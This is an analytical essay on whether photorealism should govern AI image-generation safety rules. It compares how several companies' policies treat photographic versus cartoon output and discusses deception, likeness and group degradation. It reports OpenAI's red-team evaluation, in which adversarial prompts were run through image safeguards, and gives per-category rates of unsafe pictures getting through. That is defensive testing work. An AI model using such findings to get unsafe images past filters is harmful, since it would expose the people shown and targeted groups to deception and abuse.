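# Does realism matter? Photorealistic and cartoon images in the safety rules for generative media

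## What realism means in a picture and how it could cause harm

Generative image and video models are AI systems that make new pictures from a written description or an existing picture. They can imitate a news photograph about as easily as a newspaper cartoon. Safety rules often treat the photograph as more dangerous, and several companies' rules, like many labelling duties, apply only to realistic output. The reasoning is that people use photographs as evidence and mostly take a drawing as somebody's view. The objection is that cartoonists insulted people and stirred up hatred long before anyone could easily fake a photograph, so a rule based only on style may miss work like theirs. The dispute is over whether a photographic look adds harm of its own, or whether the harm comes from what a picture shows, whom it shows and who sees it.

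An AI image of a woman weeping as officers arrest her can be insulting whether it looks like a press photograph or a frame from an animated film, and the White House has posted something close to each. Axios reported in *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) that in March 2025 the White House posted an AI cartoon of a crying woman held by a stern immigration officer. The cartoon imitated the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, as did thousands of portraits that ChatGPT users were making at the time. The news site Common Dreams identified the woman as Virginia Basora-Gonzalez. In January 2026 the White House posted what looked like a photograph of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing during her arrest in Minnesota. Brook and Raza (2026) reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*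 that the homeland security secretary's account had posted the same picture, but with a neutral expression on Levy Armstrong's face. Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest, and she does not appear to cry at any point in more than seven minutes of video.

Both pictures mock a woman in custody, but the second also gives a viewer who trusts it the false belief that Levy Armstrong broke down. In Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, called the purpose of the altered picture "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. We can't tell from these two pictures how much the style contributed, because they show different women, were posted ten months apart, and the second is an edit of a real photograph. A clean comparison would change only the style and keep the same woman, tears and caption.

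### Four properties behind one word

People who call a picture realistic may mean different things by it, as media scholars noticed well before image generators existed. *Please Help Me; All I Want to Know Is* (Schreier, 2004) studied how audiences interpreted *The Blair Witch Project*, a horror film shot to look like found footage. It separates three independent ways to judge whether something is real: by the type of product (fact, fiction or a hybrid), by how plausible the content is, and by how real the presentation feels.

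*Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2024) starts from two kinds of realism in AI images, a distinction taken from Louise Pouliot and Paul Cowen's 2007 work on media effects. Factual realism concerns style, meaning whether a picture avoids distortion and visible artifice. Psychological realism concerns whether the viewer judges the content to be plausible and able to exist in the real world. The term "factual realism" is slightly misleading, because a picture can have a lot of it even when everything it shows is false.

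Safety rules need a slightly finer division because they must also cover who is in the picture and what its viewers have been told.

Photorealism is the look of a photograph or camera footage, whatever the picture shows. Some researchers define it differently. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measures it by how badly people do at telling an image from a real photograph. This avoids asking them for a subjective judgment of style, but it makes the score depend partly on what the image shows. For example, the images that Peng and colleagues collected include an elderly woman standing beside a savage-looking dragon. Even if the lighting and skin were perfect, people would guess that a machine had made the image, so it would count as barely photorealistic on this measure despite looking exactly like a photograph.

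People also trust images that don't look like photographs. In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), 20 people each rated 100 AI-generated images illustrating false claims, without knowing where the images came from. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored consistently high for credibility across several formats. The formats discussed in the study include news pages, official documents and documentary photographs. A fake screenshot of a news site gains trust from the format it imitates, much as a fake photograph does, which the study calls "evidentiary credibility transfer".

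Plausibility is whether a viewer thinks the depicted event could have happened, whatever the style. In March 2023, an AI picture of Pope Francis in a white designer puffer jacket spread across social media. Mahadevan (2023), who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute and teaches people to spot fakes, thought it was real. So did nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered a poll by the science influencer Hank Green. AI pictures of Donald Trump's arrest were made in a similar way and were just as viral, but fooled fewer people. Mahadevan suggests this may be because popes do wear showy clothes, little was at stake, and no political camp had a motive to fact-check the pope picture quickly. Only the first reason is about plausibility, and an influencer's followers are not a random sample. Still, the pictures of both men were photorealistic, so photorealism alone does not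 explain why more people believed the one of the pope.

Likeness is the recognisable appearance of a particular real person, in any style. A deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered media that could pass for a genuine recording) usually contains a likeness, but a sketch can contain one too. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, trace the legal idea to a French ruling of 1858, in which a court ordered the seizure of unauthorised illustrations of a famous actress on her deathbed. Their definition is narrower, because it also requires that viewers be unsure whether the picture really represents the person. This suits advertisements with celebrity doubles but suits caricature less well, since a caricature exaggerates someone's features, often to mock, and the artist wants everyone to be certain who is meant. An 1898 cartoon reproduced by Hamilton (2019),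 in *In a battle for readers, two media barons sparked a war*, contains two likenesses without any photorealism. It shows the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer, drawn as Pinocchio, bursting in on President McKinley in his office.

The remaining property is whether viewers know that the image is synthetic, which depends more on how they encounter it than on the image itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that "AI-generated" describes how an image was made and tells us very little about how anyone will see it. For example, the picture of the Pope's jacket first appeared in a forum for users of the image generator Midjourney, where its origin was clear, according to Hyperallergic's *AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet*. An unrelated Twitter user then reposted it without context, so the same picture reached people who had not been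 told it was synthetic.

Different viewers can also interpret the same post differently. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Fortune that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the crying picture as a meme at once, but their grandparents might not, and would ask about it because it looked real.

Viewers cannot reliably tell real photographs from realistic AI-generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from Midjourney images and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result may not hold for the average AI picture online, but someone who wants to deceive will also choose convincing images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment in which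 people judged AI-generated White faces to be human more often than actual human faces, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. By contrast, openly synthetic images are so plainly drawn or artificial that hardly any viewer takes them for a recording.

### How often the properties come apart

Photorealistic images often show unlikely scenes, at least among those that enthusiasts post. Peng and colleagues gathered 30,824 images that 49 Instagram and 60 Twitter accounts had posted between July 2022 and August 2023, and coded 4,335 of them by hand. Of these, 3,643 (84%) were photorealistic. Among the photorealistic images, 58.2% of those from Twitter and 60.8% of those from Instagram contained surreal combinations, which the codebook defines as unnatural pairings of people, objects or situations that do not typically occur together. One image shows Pope Francis riding a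 skateboard, and another shows a clump of people floating in mid-air.

The researchers sampled accounts devoted to AI images, which they found by starting from news stories about viral fakes and following mentions and recommendations. The percentages therefore describe what keen early users liked to post and cannot be generalised to all AI images. Surreal images can also be believable: a pope in a fashionable puffer jacket is arguably an odd pairing too, and a great many people believed it. The coders recorded what each picture contained, but nobody asked viewers whether they would believe it.

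Peng and colleagues rate the potential of such images, including surreal ones, to misinform as very high because the pictures look professional, feature famous faces and rarely show signs of being AI-generated. Fewer than 9% had visible production flaws, and no more than 1.5% on either platform carried an AI watermark. They may be right, but they infer from the images' style that people will believe them, and the study did not test that inference.

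Two images can show the same act in the same photographic style and differ in plausibility because of who is in them. One photographic image in the sample shows Donald Trump kissing Queen Elizabeth II, which the researchers call implausible and absurd. In September 2026, fake photographic images of Trump kissing the White House aide Natalie Harp on a golf course drew millions of views. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *REVEALED*, found that these images had fooled some people despite badly distorted hands.

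Drawings can spread false beliefs too. Early in 1897 the *New York Journal* gave two-thirds of a page to Frederic Remington's picture of three Spanish officials searching a naked woman in the open aboard a ship. The searches had happened, but Hamilton explains that women carried them out behind closed doors. Clemencia Arango, one of the passengers, said so herself, and *The Olivette Search Outrage*, a newspaper commentary of the time, quoted her account. It complained that Congressman Amos Cummings had already brought a resolution that took the false version for granted. It is impossible to say now how much of this was due to the drawing and how much to the article it illustrated, but readers were not protected from the false version by being able to see that an artist had drawn the picture.

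| Picture | Photographic look | Plausible event | Likeness of a real person | Do viewers know it is no recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Francis in a puffer jacket | Yes | To many viewers | Yes | In the Midjourney forum, yes; on Twitter, often not |
| Donald Trump kissing Queen Elizabeth II | Yes | Hardly | Yes, of two people | Probably most do, because of the scene itself |
| President McKinley interrupted by Pulitzer as Pinocchio | No | No, though the charge that Pulitzer lies may persuade | Yes, of two people | Yes |
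| Remington's ship search | No | Yes | Doubtful; few readers can have known the woman's face | Yes, but not that the scene was false |

The last column does not show whether viewers believe what a picture depicts, which matters for drawings because someone can know that a picture is not a recording and still believe it. Viewers who learn that no camera took a fake photograph usually stop believing in the event, because they have lost their main reason to believe in it. Remington's readers based their belief on the newspaper and on what they already thought of Spain, so knowing that his picture was a drawing did not remove their reasons to believe it.

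### Five routes from a picture to harm

A route to harm is a way an image can cause damage. Most worries about generated pictures involve one of five routes.

- Deception: viewers come to believe that something happened which did not, and they judge or act on that belief.
- Violation of the person shown: somebody puts a real person into a scene without consent, and the person suffers for it whether or not anyone is fooled.
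- Degradation of a group: the picture presents a group as criminal, ridiculous or less than human, and its members lose standing or safety as a result.
- Mobilisation of people already hostile: the picture persuades nobody new, but it gives those who dislike the target a shared joke, a signal or a push to act.
- Loss of trust in recordings: once people have met enough convincing fakes, they stop believing genuine footage as well.

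One picture can cause harm in several of these ways at once. The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong misinforms viewers about her, humiliates her and entertains people who were glad of her arrest. Other pictures cause harm mainly in one way. In February 2026, a post on President Trump's account showed Barack and Michelle Obama as primates in a jungle, according to Hays Post's *Trump posts another doctored photo critical of Obamas* (2026). No viewer would take that for a real event. The harm comes from an old racist comparison rather than from deception, and it affects many more people than the Obamas.

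Mobilisation is harder to establish, because the effects of enjoying an image are harder to see than the enjoyment itself. The political scientist Jacob Neiheisel told Axios that the people who took offence at the deportation memes would never have joined Trump's coalition anyway, and that "the ones who get it, really like it". His remarks describe the audience for the memes, but do not show whether the memes lead its members to do anything they would not have done otherwise.

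Bariach and colleagues list seven kinds of harm from generated likenesses, including reputational, sexual and security harms. Another is "illocutionary" harm, in which a fake can force its target to issue a denial. The White House had to issue one over the golf course pictures, telling reporters that they were clearly fake. A cartoon of the same kiss would hardly have called for a denial, so the photographic look seems to create this burden. But the taxonomy covers only identifiable people, so it leaves out a hateful caricature of an ethnic group that shows no one in particular. Bariach and colleagues also warn that the harm in generated imagery depends not only on whether a picture is "photorealistic-but-fake" but also on what it implies about its subject.

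Generated images could also cause harm by reducing trust, either in the source that publishes them or in recordings generally. Michael Spikes, who researches news media literacy at Northwestern University, told Fortune he was worried about trust in the federal government as a source of accurate information. A dishonest cartoon on an official account might well damage that trust. But a cartoon gives nobody a reason to doubt the next photograph, so the style of an image affects trust in recordings almost by definition, though how much is an open question.

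### Changing the style and nothing else

The question about the two crying women can now be put more exactly. Let *c* be the content of a picture, and keep the person shown, the caption and the audience the same. Let *H* be the harm that follows by one particular route. Then compare the harm to be expected from the photographic version with the harm to be expected from the drawn one:

$$D(c) = E[H \mid c, \text{photographic}] - E[H \mid c, \text{drawn}]$$

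If *D* differs from zero, realism is a meaningful variable for that route. It is the main variable only if *D* is also larger in size than the differences that content, target and context make when the style is held constant. *D* can also be negative. Rand thought that by calling the altered photograph a "meme", the White House presented it as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, and so shielded it from criticism. If a cartoon has that protection without the label, an insult might spread further as a cartoon than as a photorealistic image.

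Some invented numbers show how the two conditions differ. Suppose that 40% of viewers believe a photographic image of a politician taking a bribe, that 10% believe a drawing of the same scene, and that harm rises in proportion to belief. *D* is then 30 points. Now suppose that belief drops to 2% when the photographic image shows a dragon handing over the money. Changing the content has moved the harm by 38 points, more than the 30 points from changing the style, so realism matters here but is not the main variable. For the dragon picture, *D* cannot exceed 2 points, however good the rendering is. The size of *D* therefore depends on *c*, so "does realism matter?" has no single answer even within one route.

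Holding the content *c* fixed is difficult in practice. In *POET* (2025), a user study of a tool that expands people's prompts for image generators, one participant noticed that illustrated outputs often exaggerated the breasts of female characters. A generator asked for the same woman as a photograph and as a cartoon may therefore produce two different bodies, and anyone comparing them would mistake a difference in content for an effect of style. Caricature is the extreme case, because its exaggeration is both style and content. One solution is to use a plain drawing that traces the photograph line for line, which isolates the look but resembles few of the cartoons that people post. Another is to compare typical photographs with typical cartoons, which is closer to what a company has to deal with but no longer measures realism alone.

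Changing a picture's style usually also changes what viewers believe about its origin. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* finds that research on AI faces has tended to study the image and the belief separately. Some experiments change the image without controlling what viewers believe about its origin. Others show everyone the same real photographs and change only the description, "authentic" or "AI-generated". Separating the two effects matters for *D*. If the gap between the photographic and drawn versions closes once everyone knows that both are synthetic, then the photographic look caused harm by hiding the picture's origin, and disclosure might be enough to prevent it. If part of the gap remains, the look has some effect of its own that disclosure would not remove.

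## How AI companies' rules use realism

Before a company releases an image generator, it has to decide how much a photographic look matters, usually without a measured value of *D*. OpenAI explains some of its decisions in system cards, which report a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, has a short section on new safety challenges that lists only realism. OpenAI warns that the model "allows for heightened realism that could, absent safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes", including political and sexual pictures of real people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, repeats the warning almost word for word.

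### Realism as the new risk

OpenAI says that its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into ChatGPT in March 2025, describes "marginal risks", meaning those that the new model adds to the risks of older ones. Older generators could already draw an insulting cartoon, so a model that draws the same cartoon slightly better adds little marginal risk, even if such cartoons do a lot of harm in total. A model that makes more convincing fake photographs does add marginal risk. The addendum's warning about heightened realism therefore shows what OpenAI thinks has changed, but it is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would rank photographs against cartoons.

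In 2025 OpenAI listed three capabilities that brought new risks: transforming pictures that users upload, producing images that can look like photographs, and following detailed instructions, including those for rendering text and diagrams. By April 2026 only the ability to produce photorealistic images remained on the list.

Two of the 2025 rules used photorealism as a test. OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded pictures of photorealistic children, but users could still generate a photorealistic child from scratch, subject to the other rules. This makes sense if the worry is about real children, since a realistic child in an uploaded picture is quite likely to exist and one the model invents does not. Photorealism was therefore a proxy, or easily checked stand-in, for the likeness of an actual child. OpenAI checked for it with a classifier, which sometimes mistakes young-looking adults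 for children.

The other rule concerned violence. OpenAI generally allowed violence in "artistic, creative or fictional contexts" but aimed to stop photorealistic, graphically violent pictures "in certain contexts", which it did not list. A picture can be both fictional and photorealistic, like a still from an invented war film, or neither, like a drawing of an actual massacre, and it's hard to tell from the wording how OpenAI would treat either. Nor did OpenAI say whether it feared that people would believe the gore was real or only that it would upset them. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) suggests the second, at least for the feed of Sora, its video product, from which OpenAI removed "realistic graphic violence or sexual acts" to keep the feed enjoyable for broad audiences. If so, *D* is positive here for a reason unrelated to deception, because a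 realistic wound can be sickening even to someone who knows that it is fake.

OpenAI loosened its rule on public figures just as its pictures became more realistic. It had tried to block all images of public figures, in any style, with its earlier DALL·E models. With the 4o generator, it allowed images of adult public figures so that people could use them for educational, historical, satirical and political purposes. It let public figures opt out and kept its bans on violent, hateful and erotic material. The timing suggests that OpenAI did not see photorealism as the overriding danger.

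OpenAI was more cautious about video. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it launched the video model in September 2025 with restrictions on uploading any picture that featured a photorealistic person. It said the model's "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. Some other launch limits depended on who was shown, not on how realistic they looked. Users could not generate public figures from a text description, and OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not opted in through a feature called cameo.

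OpenAI's limit on uploading photographs of people lasted about half a year. In March 2026, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people pictured had agreed. OpenAI still applied stricter rules to these videos than to still images, citing Sora's "greater realism" and the addition of motion and sound.

Neither version now applies to a consumer product, because OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a great deal of computing power; safety was not the stated reason. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for developers' access. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company plans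 to bring Sora back.

### The rules that ignore style

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to everything people do with its products. They use the word "photorealistic" once, in a rule against using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". Even here photorealism is only an example, and the test is whether an image or voice could mislead people about what is authentic. A very faithful drawing or a photorealistic picture of a senator riding a dragon would rarely do that.

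The remaining bans relevant to pictures don't depend on style. They cover threats, harassment and defamation, intimate images without consent, terrorism and "hate-based violence", and any sexualisation of children. A user who makes a cartoon to harass a classmate breaks the same rule as one who makes a fake photograph. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance was even stricter about source material. It required explicit consent before anyone edited a picture of a real individual, with no exception for turning a photograph into a cartoon.

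OpenAI's public list, however, has no general ban on hateful depictions of groups, whether photorealistic or not. A drawing that presents an ethnic group as vermin but doesn't threaten or name anyone is not obviously harassment, defamation or violence. OpenAI tests its image generator for hateful output, so its internal policy presumably covers such a drawing.

Those tests are in the Images 2.5 card. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system, including its checks on the request before generation, on uploaded pictures, and on the finished image. For each prompt, the system either produced a safe picture, blocked an unsafe one, or showed an unsafe one to the user. The table gives the share of prompts with the last outcome for the older model and for both versions of the new one, Sunburst and Flare.

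| Policy area | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
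| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
| All areas | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

With Sunburst, 0.36% of the hate prompts and 0.35% of the political prompts led to the user seeing an unsafe picture. These are failure rates under deliberate attack and don't measure how often ordinary users come across such pictures. They also rest on very few cases. OpenAI gives only percentages, but the three political figures match one, two and three unsafe pictures out of 282 prompts, and the hate figure matches two out of 555. OpenAI reports that none of the differences between the old and new models in this outcome is statistically significant. The near-identical figures don't show that hateful and political pictures are equally well controlled or equally dangerous.

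More importantly for the dispute about realism, OpenAI doesn't break down its results by style. The hate figure may combine fake photographs with caricatures, and an average can hide a weakness in either. If 500 of 555 hate prompts had asked for photographs and 55 for cartoons, and both failures were cartoons, the filter would have missed 3.6% of the cartoon prompts and none of the photographic ones, but the published figure would still be 0.36%. Both failures could equally have been photographs.

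The deepfakes that OpenAI warned about at the start of the card are also hard to find in the results. Some must fall under "sexual" or "political". OpenAI counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. Readers outside the company can't tell from these categories whether heightened realism made the safeguards fail more often. The April card gave even less detail. It reported that 27 of 3,112 prompts led to an unsafe picture that no safeguard caught, but it didn't divide them by category.

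For Sora 2, OpenAI separated its safeguard results for nudity and sexual content by whether a real person's likeness was used. It reported that the safeguards stopped 98.40% of unsafe output with a likeness and 96.04% without one. It could report results for photorealistic and drawn output separately in the same way.

### Offence and real-world harm

Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, publicly defended the company's more permissive 2025 rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), published the week the 4o generator came out. Jang described a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing "real-world harm".

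Jang argues that employees of an AI company should not be the arbiters of what other people may create, and writes that they are regularly surprised by good uses they had not imagined. In Jang's account, broad bans feel safest to the people who write them because the possible harms are vivid, while the jokes, lessons and small pleasures that the bans prevent are harder to see. Jang thinks it unfair to require that each of these be justified against a hypothetical worst case. Staff who felt uncomfortable about "offensive" content were therefore supposed to ask whether the discomfort came from their own opinions and preferences or from a potential for real-world harm.

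Jang's examples show what the older approach got wrong. The model used to refuse to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. Jang also explains that swastikas have a painful history but appear in educational and cultural settings, so OpenAI chose to work on recognising harmful uses instead of banning the symbol. OpenAI kept the stricter option for anything involving minors.

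Some of OpenAI's figures support the claim that refusals also block acceptable requests. Its outside testers had produced 1,266 test cases involving violent, abusive or hateful pictures. With the filters alone, the 4o system avoided unsafe output 91.4% of the time and fulfilled 91.7% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the first number to 95.2% but lowered the second to 79.5%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra pictures would have done, which the figures don't measure.

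Jang's argument can go wrong when applied to caricature. Suppose a policy team asks what real-world harm an image would do. A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe would make people believe something false about an identifiable person, perhaps just before an election. A single cartoon of immigrants as rats probably changes very little. Any harm from such cartoons is likely to build up over many pictures and viewers, and to reach people who never saw any of them. A team that demands a traceable harm from each picture will therefore tend to treat the cartoon as merely offensive, even if such cartoons do more damage in total than the fake photographs. This test gives more weight to deception than to degrading groups or mobilising people who are already hostile.

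Jang is right that refusing the request about Asian eyes was crude, since most people who type it presumably want an ordinary portrait. But the same request can also produce a racist caricature. Once the company accepts it, the company relies on its check of the finished picture to tell the two apart, and the Images 2.5 results don't show how well that check works for drawings.

Jang never claims that drawings are harmless, and the 4o rules still barred hateful pictures. The principle that discomfort is not evidence of harm seems correct, but it doesn't follow that a picture without a demonstrable harm of its own is merely offensive. Jang does not say how to count harm that builds up slowly. There may also have been less principled reasons for the change. The Decoder, reporting on the post, noted that AI companies were under political pressure to make their moderation "less woke".

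### Other companies' choices

Google does not separate offence from harm in the way Jang recommends. In its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google says it aims for the chatbot to avoid "real-world harm or offense". Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers users of its generative products more widely, and Google Cloud lists the safety filters for images that developers generate on Vertex AI, its platform for building with AI models.

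xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has changed its name twice since Elon Musk merged it into SpaceX. It became SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, the second time after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Its current rules are in the acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026). Midjourney, whose generator produced the pope in the puffer jacket, sets out its rules in Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*. Stability AI, known for the Stable Diffusion models, has a general policy, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, and a help page that describes how it handles public figures, Stability AI's *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?*

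ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, makes the video model Seedance. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (February 2026) reported that Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese app for the model, had stopped accepting "real-human-like photos or videos" as reference subjects. The change followed public alarm about identity forgery.

| Company | What triggers the rule | Does style matter? | Reason given |
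|---|---|---|---|
| Google, developer filters (Google Cloud) | Celebrities, children, hate, violence, sexual content | Yes for celebrities and for one filter on children; no mention of it for hate, violence or sexual content | To prevent inappropriate content |
| Google, Gemini app (Google) | Gratuitous violence, dehumanising claims about groups, explicit sexual material, exploitation of children | No | To avoid real-world harm or offence |
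| xAI, now SpaceXSI | Sexualising, defaming or deceptively impersonating real people; sexualising children | No | Legality, responsibility and safety for humanity |
| Midjourney | Gore, nudity, content derogatory to a community, inflammatory pictures of public figures, deception | No | To keep the service welcoming to as many people as possible |
| Stability AI | A suspected request for a public figure; separately, hateful content, intimate images and suggestive depictions of minors | Yes for public figures; the other bans have no style test | To prevent photorealistic images of public figures |
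| ByteDance, Seedance (TechNode) | Reference photos or videos that look like real people | Yes | To keep a "healthy and sustainable creative environment" |

The rules differ widely on the picture of the Obamas as primates, even though none of the relevant clauses depends on style. Google's guidelines for Gemini cover almost exactly this case by ruling out "malicious comparisons to animals" that present protected groups as less than human. Midjourney bars content that people may see as racist, as well as offensive pictures of public figures. SpaceXSI has no clause on hate speech. Its ban on portraying a person in a defamatory manner might cover the picture, as might its general words about harmful and abusive activities, but the defamation ban would be harder to apply to a similar picture of anonymous Black people.

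SpaceXSI's specific clauses are mostly about identifiable people. xAI's January 2025 policy already barred pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, and the current one, which followed the scandal over Grok's sexualised edits, also bars undressing real people. A user who "nudifies" a real woman breaks that clause whether the image looks like a photograph or an anime frame.

Google and OpenAI differ on violence. The Gemini guidelines exclude gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", while OpenAI generally allowed fictional violence in 2025 but was stricter about photorealistic gore. Google also says it considers artistic and educational context, so the two companies may differ less in practice.

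Midjourney is the clearest exception to the idea that companies worry mainly about photorealistic images. It was an early source of convincing fakes, and it forbids using its images to deceive, but its longest rules are about content that people find shocking or disrespectful. Under their wording, an ordinary editorial cartoon could be too "inflammatory". Midjourney justifies these rules by the comfort of its community, although they also apply to pictures that users make on private servers, where there is hardly a community to protect. Its approach restricts far more harmful caricature than OpenAI's, which addresses the worry that OpenAI undercounts that harm, but it also restricts a lot of satire, the drawback Jang had in mind.

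### When the cartoon is the safeguard

Stability AI goes furthest in treating a drawing as a safe alternative to a photorealistic image. If its system detects with moderate confidence that a user is asking for a public figure, it changes the request instead of refusing it, so that the result is "stylized", usually as a cartoon. Stability AI says this prevents photorealistic images of public figures while still allowing a creative interpretation with "recognizable features".

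Substituting a cartoon for a photorealistic image is a sensible guard against deception. Few people who see a cartoon of a president collapsing on a staircase will wonder whether it happened, and the user still gets a picture. When the system misjudges a request, a cartoon also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, though someone who wanted a photorealistic image of an invented person may find the cartoon no more useful.

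The default does not change what the image shows. If a user asks for a public figure in a degrading scene and no other filter blocks the request, the result is a drawing of that person, still recognisable, in that scene. The White House's cartoon of the weeping woman also showed a recognisable person in a degrading scene, although she was not a public figure. The default should reduce harm where people might believe the picture, but it may make no difference to someone who objects to being shown in the scene at all. Stability AI's separate ban on hateful content would have to deal with the worst cases.

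ByteDance's rule for Seedance also favours drawings, but its purpose is to protect people's likenesses. *Seedance 2.0 Basics*, from the video company Luma AI, warns users that Seedance may block clearly identifiable realistic faces and suggests illustrated or cartoon characters instead. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* tells users that they can still get human faces by describing them in text. Comfy's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 real human video generation* says that living people need verification before a user may animate their portraits but AI-generated people do not, whereas a rule against realism itself would restrict both.

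A computer can detect a realistic face fairly easily, but it can't determine whether the face belongs to a real person, so the filter relies on how the face looks and makes mistakes. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, says that when Seedance classifies an invented face as "possibly containing a real person", the user has to register the picture as an approved asset before using it. APIYI describes the same treatment for Seedance 2.5. A filter that checks for realistic faces may well make the opposite mistake too, letting through a recognisable cartoon of a classmate because the likeness doesn't have a realistic face.

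### Is photorealism the main risk in the rules?

Realism is the main new risk that OpenAI names, and several companies treat it as the main warning sign when a picture may show a real person. Style can decide the outcome under Google's celebrity filter, Stability AI's cartoon default and ByteDance's ban on reference photos. OpenAI used style in the same way for uploaded pictures of children and of people in videos. In most of these cases, the companies seem to care about likeness or deception and use the photographic look as a convenient sign of either. Gore is different, because the companies may want to avoid the realistic look itself.

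Most of the written rules cover cartoons, contrary to critics who say that policy ignores them. Midjourney and SpaceXSI have no photorealism test, and none of the companies that ban hateful content limit the ban to realistic pictures. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) likewise forbid content that "attacks or dehumanizes a group", with no mention of how it looks. The critics have a better case against SpaceXSI, whose rules don't mention hate speech, and Stability AI, which uses cartoons as a safe default.

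They may also be right about enforcement, but there is much less evidence about it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it had examined in 2023 published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 are more informative, but they still don't show whether a hateful cartoon is more likely to get through than a hateful photograph.

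## Whether a photographic look makes false claims more believable

OpenAI's warning about "more convincing deepfakes" assumes that people believe a false claim more readily when a realistic picture comes with it. That sounds obvious, but several experiments that compared fake videos with the same lies in plain text found little difference. The case for treating photorealism as a danger in itself has four premises:

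1. People treat recordings as evidence that something happened, and they are usually right to.
2. A photographic fake borrows this standing, so people believe it more than they would believe the same claim in another form.
3. Some of the people who believe the fake act on it and do harm.
4. A drawing of the same event cannot borrow the standing of a recording.

If all four are true, *D* is positive for deception. If the second is false, a photographic fake may still do a lot of damage, but a typed lie would do about as much. Rules against deceptive content would then make more sense than rules against realistic output.

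### Why people trust recordings

Most of what we know about public events comes from other people's testimony. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep that testimony honest. Sometimes they correct it after the fact. In 1974 President Nixon's aides told the public that he was innocent of the Watergate cover-up, but then a tape from his own office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. More often, in Rini's view, recordings make people speak more carefully about public events, because they know that somebody may have filmed what happened. Rini calls this double role an "epistemic backstop". In the recent case of the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, her husband's video of the arrest played the corrective role, and it is the main reason we know that she didn't break down.

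According to Rini, a painting can't do this because believing it means trusting the painter. Rini had visited the ancient temple at Agrigento in Sicily and later saw Leo von Klenze's painting of it in Berlin. The painting looked wrong, but Rini could not work out why until a photograph of the ruins showed that Klenze's viewing angle is impossible. Klenze had rearranged the view to improve the composition. Here Rini follows the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, who holds that photographs give us something close to perception, while handmade pictures give us only testimony.

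Rini's main fear is therefore that a series of public disputes over possible fakes will teach people to distrust all recordings, rather than that people will believe deepfakes. Recordings would then have no more authority than paintings. Photographers have doctored pictures since long before Photoshop without causing such a collapse, but Rini replies that moving recordings grip people more than still photographs do, and that machine learning lets a liar respond quickly to a challenge. Someone who doubts one recording can normally ask for a second one from another angle, but that helps little if the liar can generate the second one too.

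The philosopher Don Fallis describes a similar threat as a matter of degree. Video has been good evidence partly because it was expensive to fake. If faking becomes cheap, Fallis said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), videos and photographs will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the idea more exact. Let *E* be an event and *V* a video that appears to show it:

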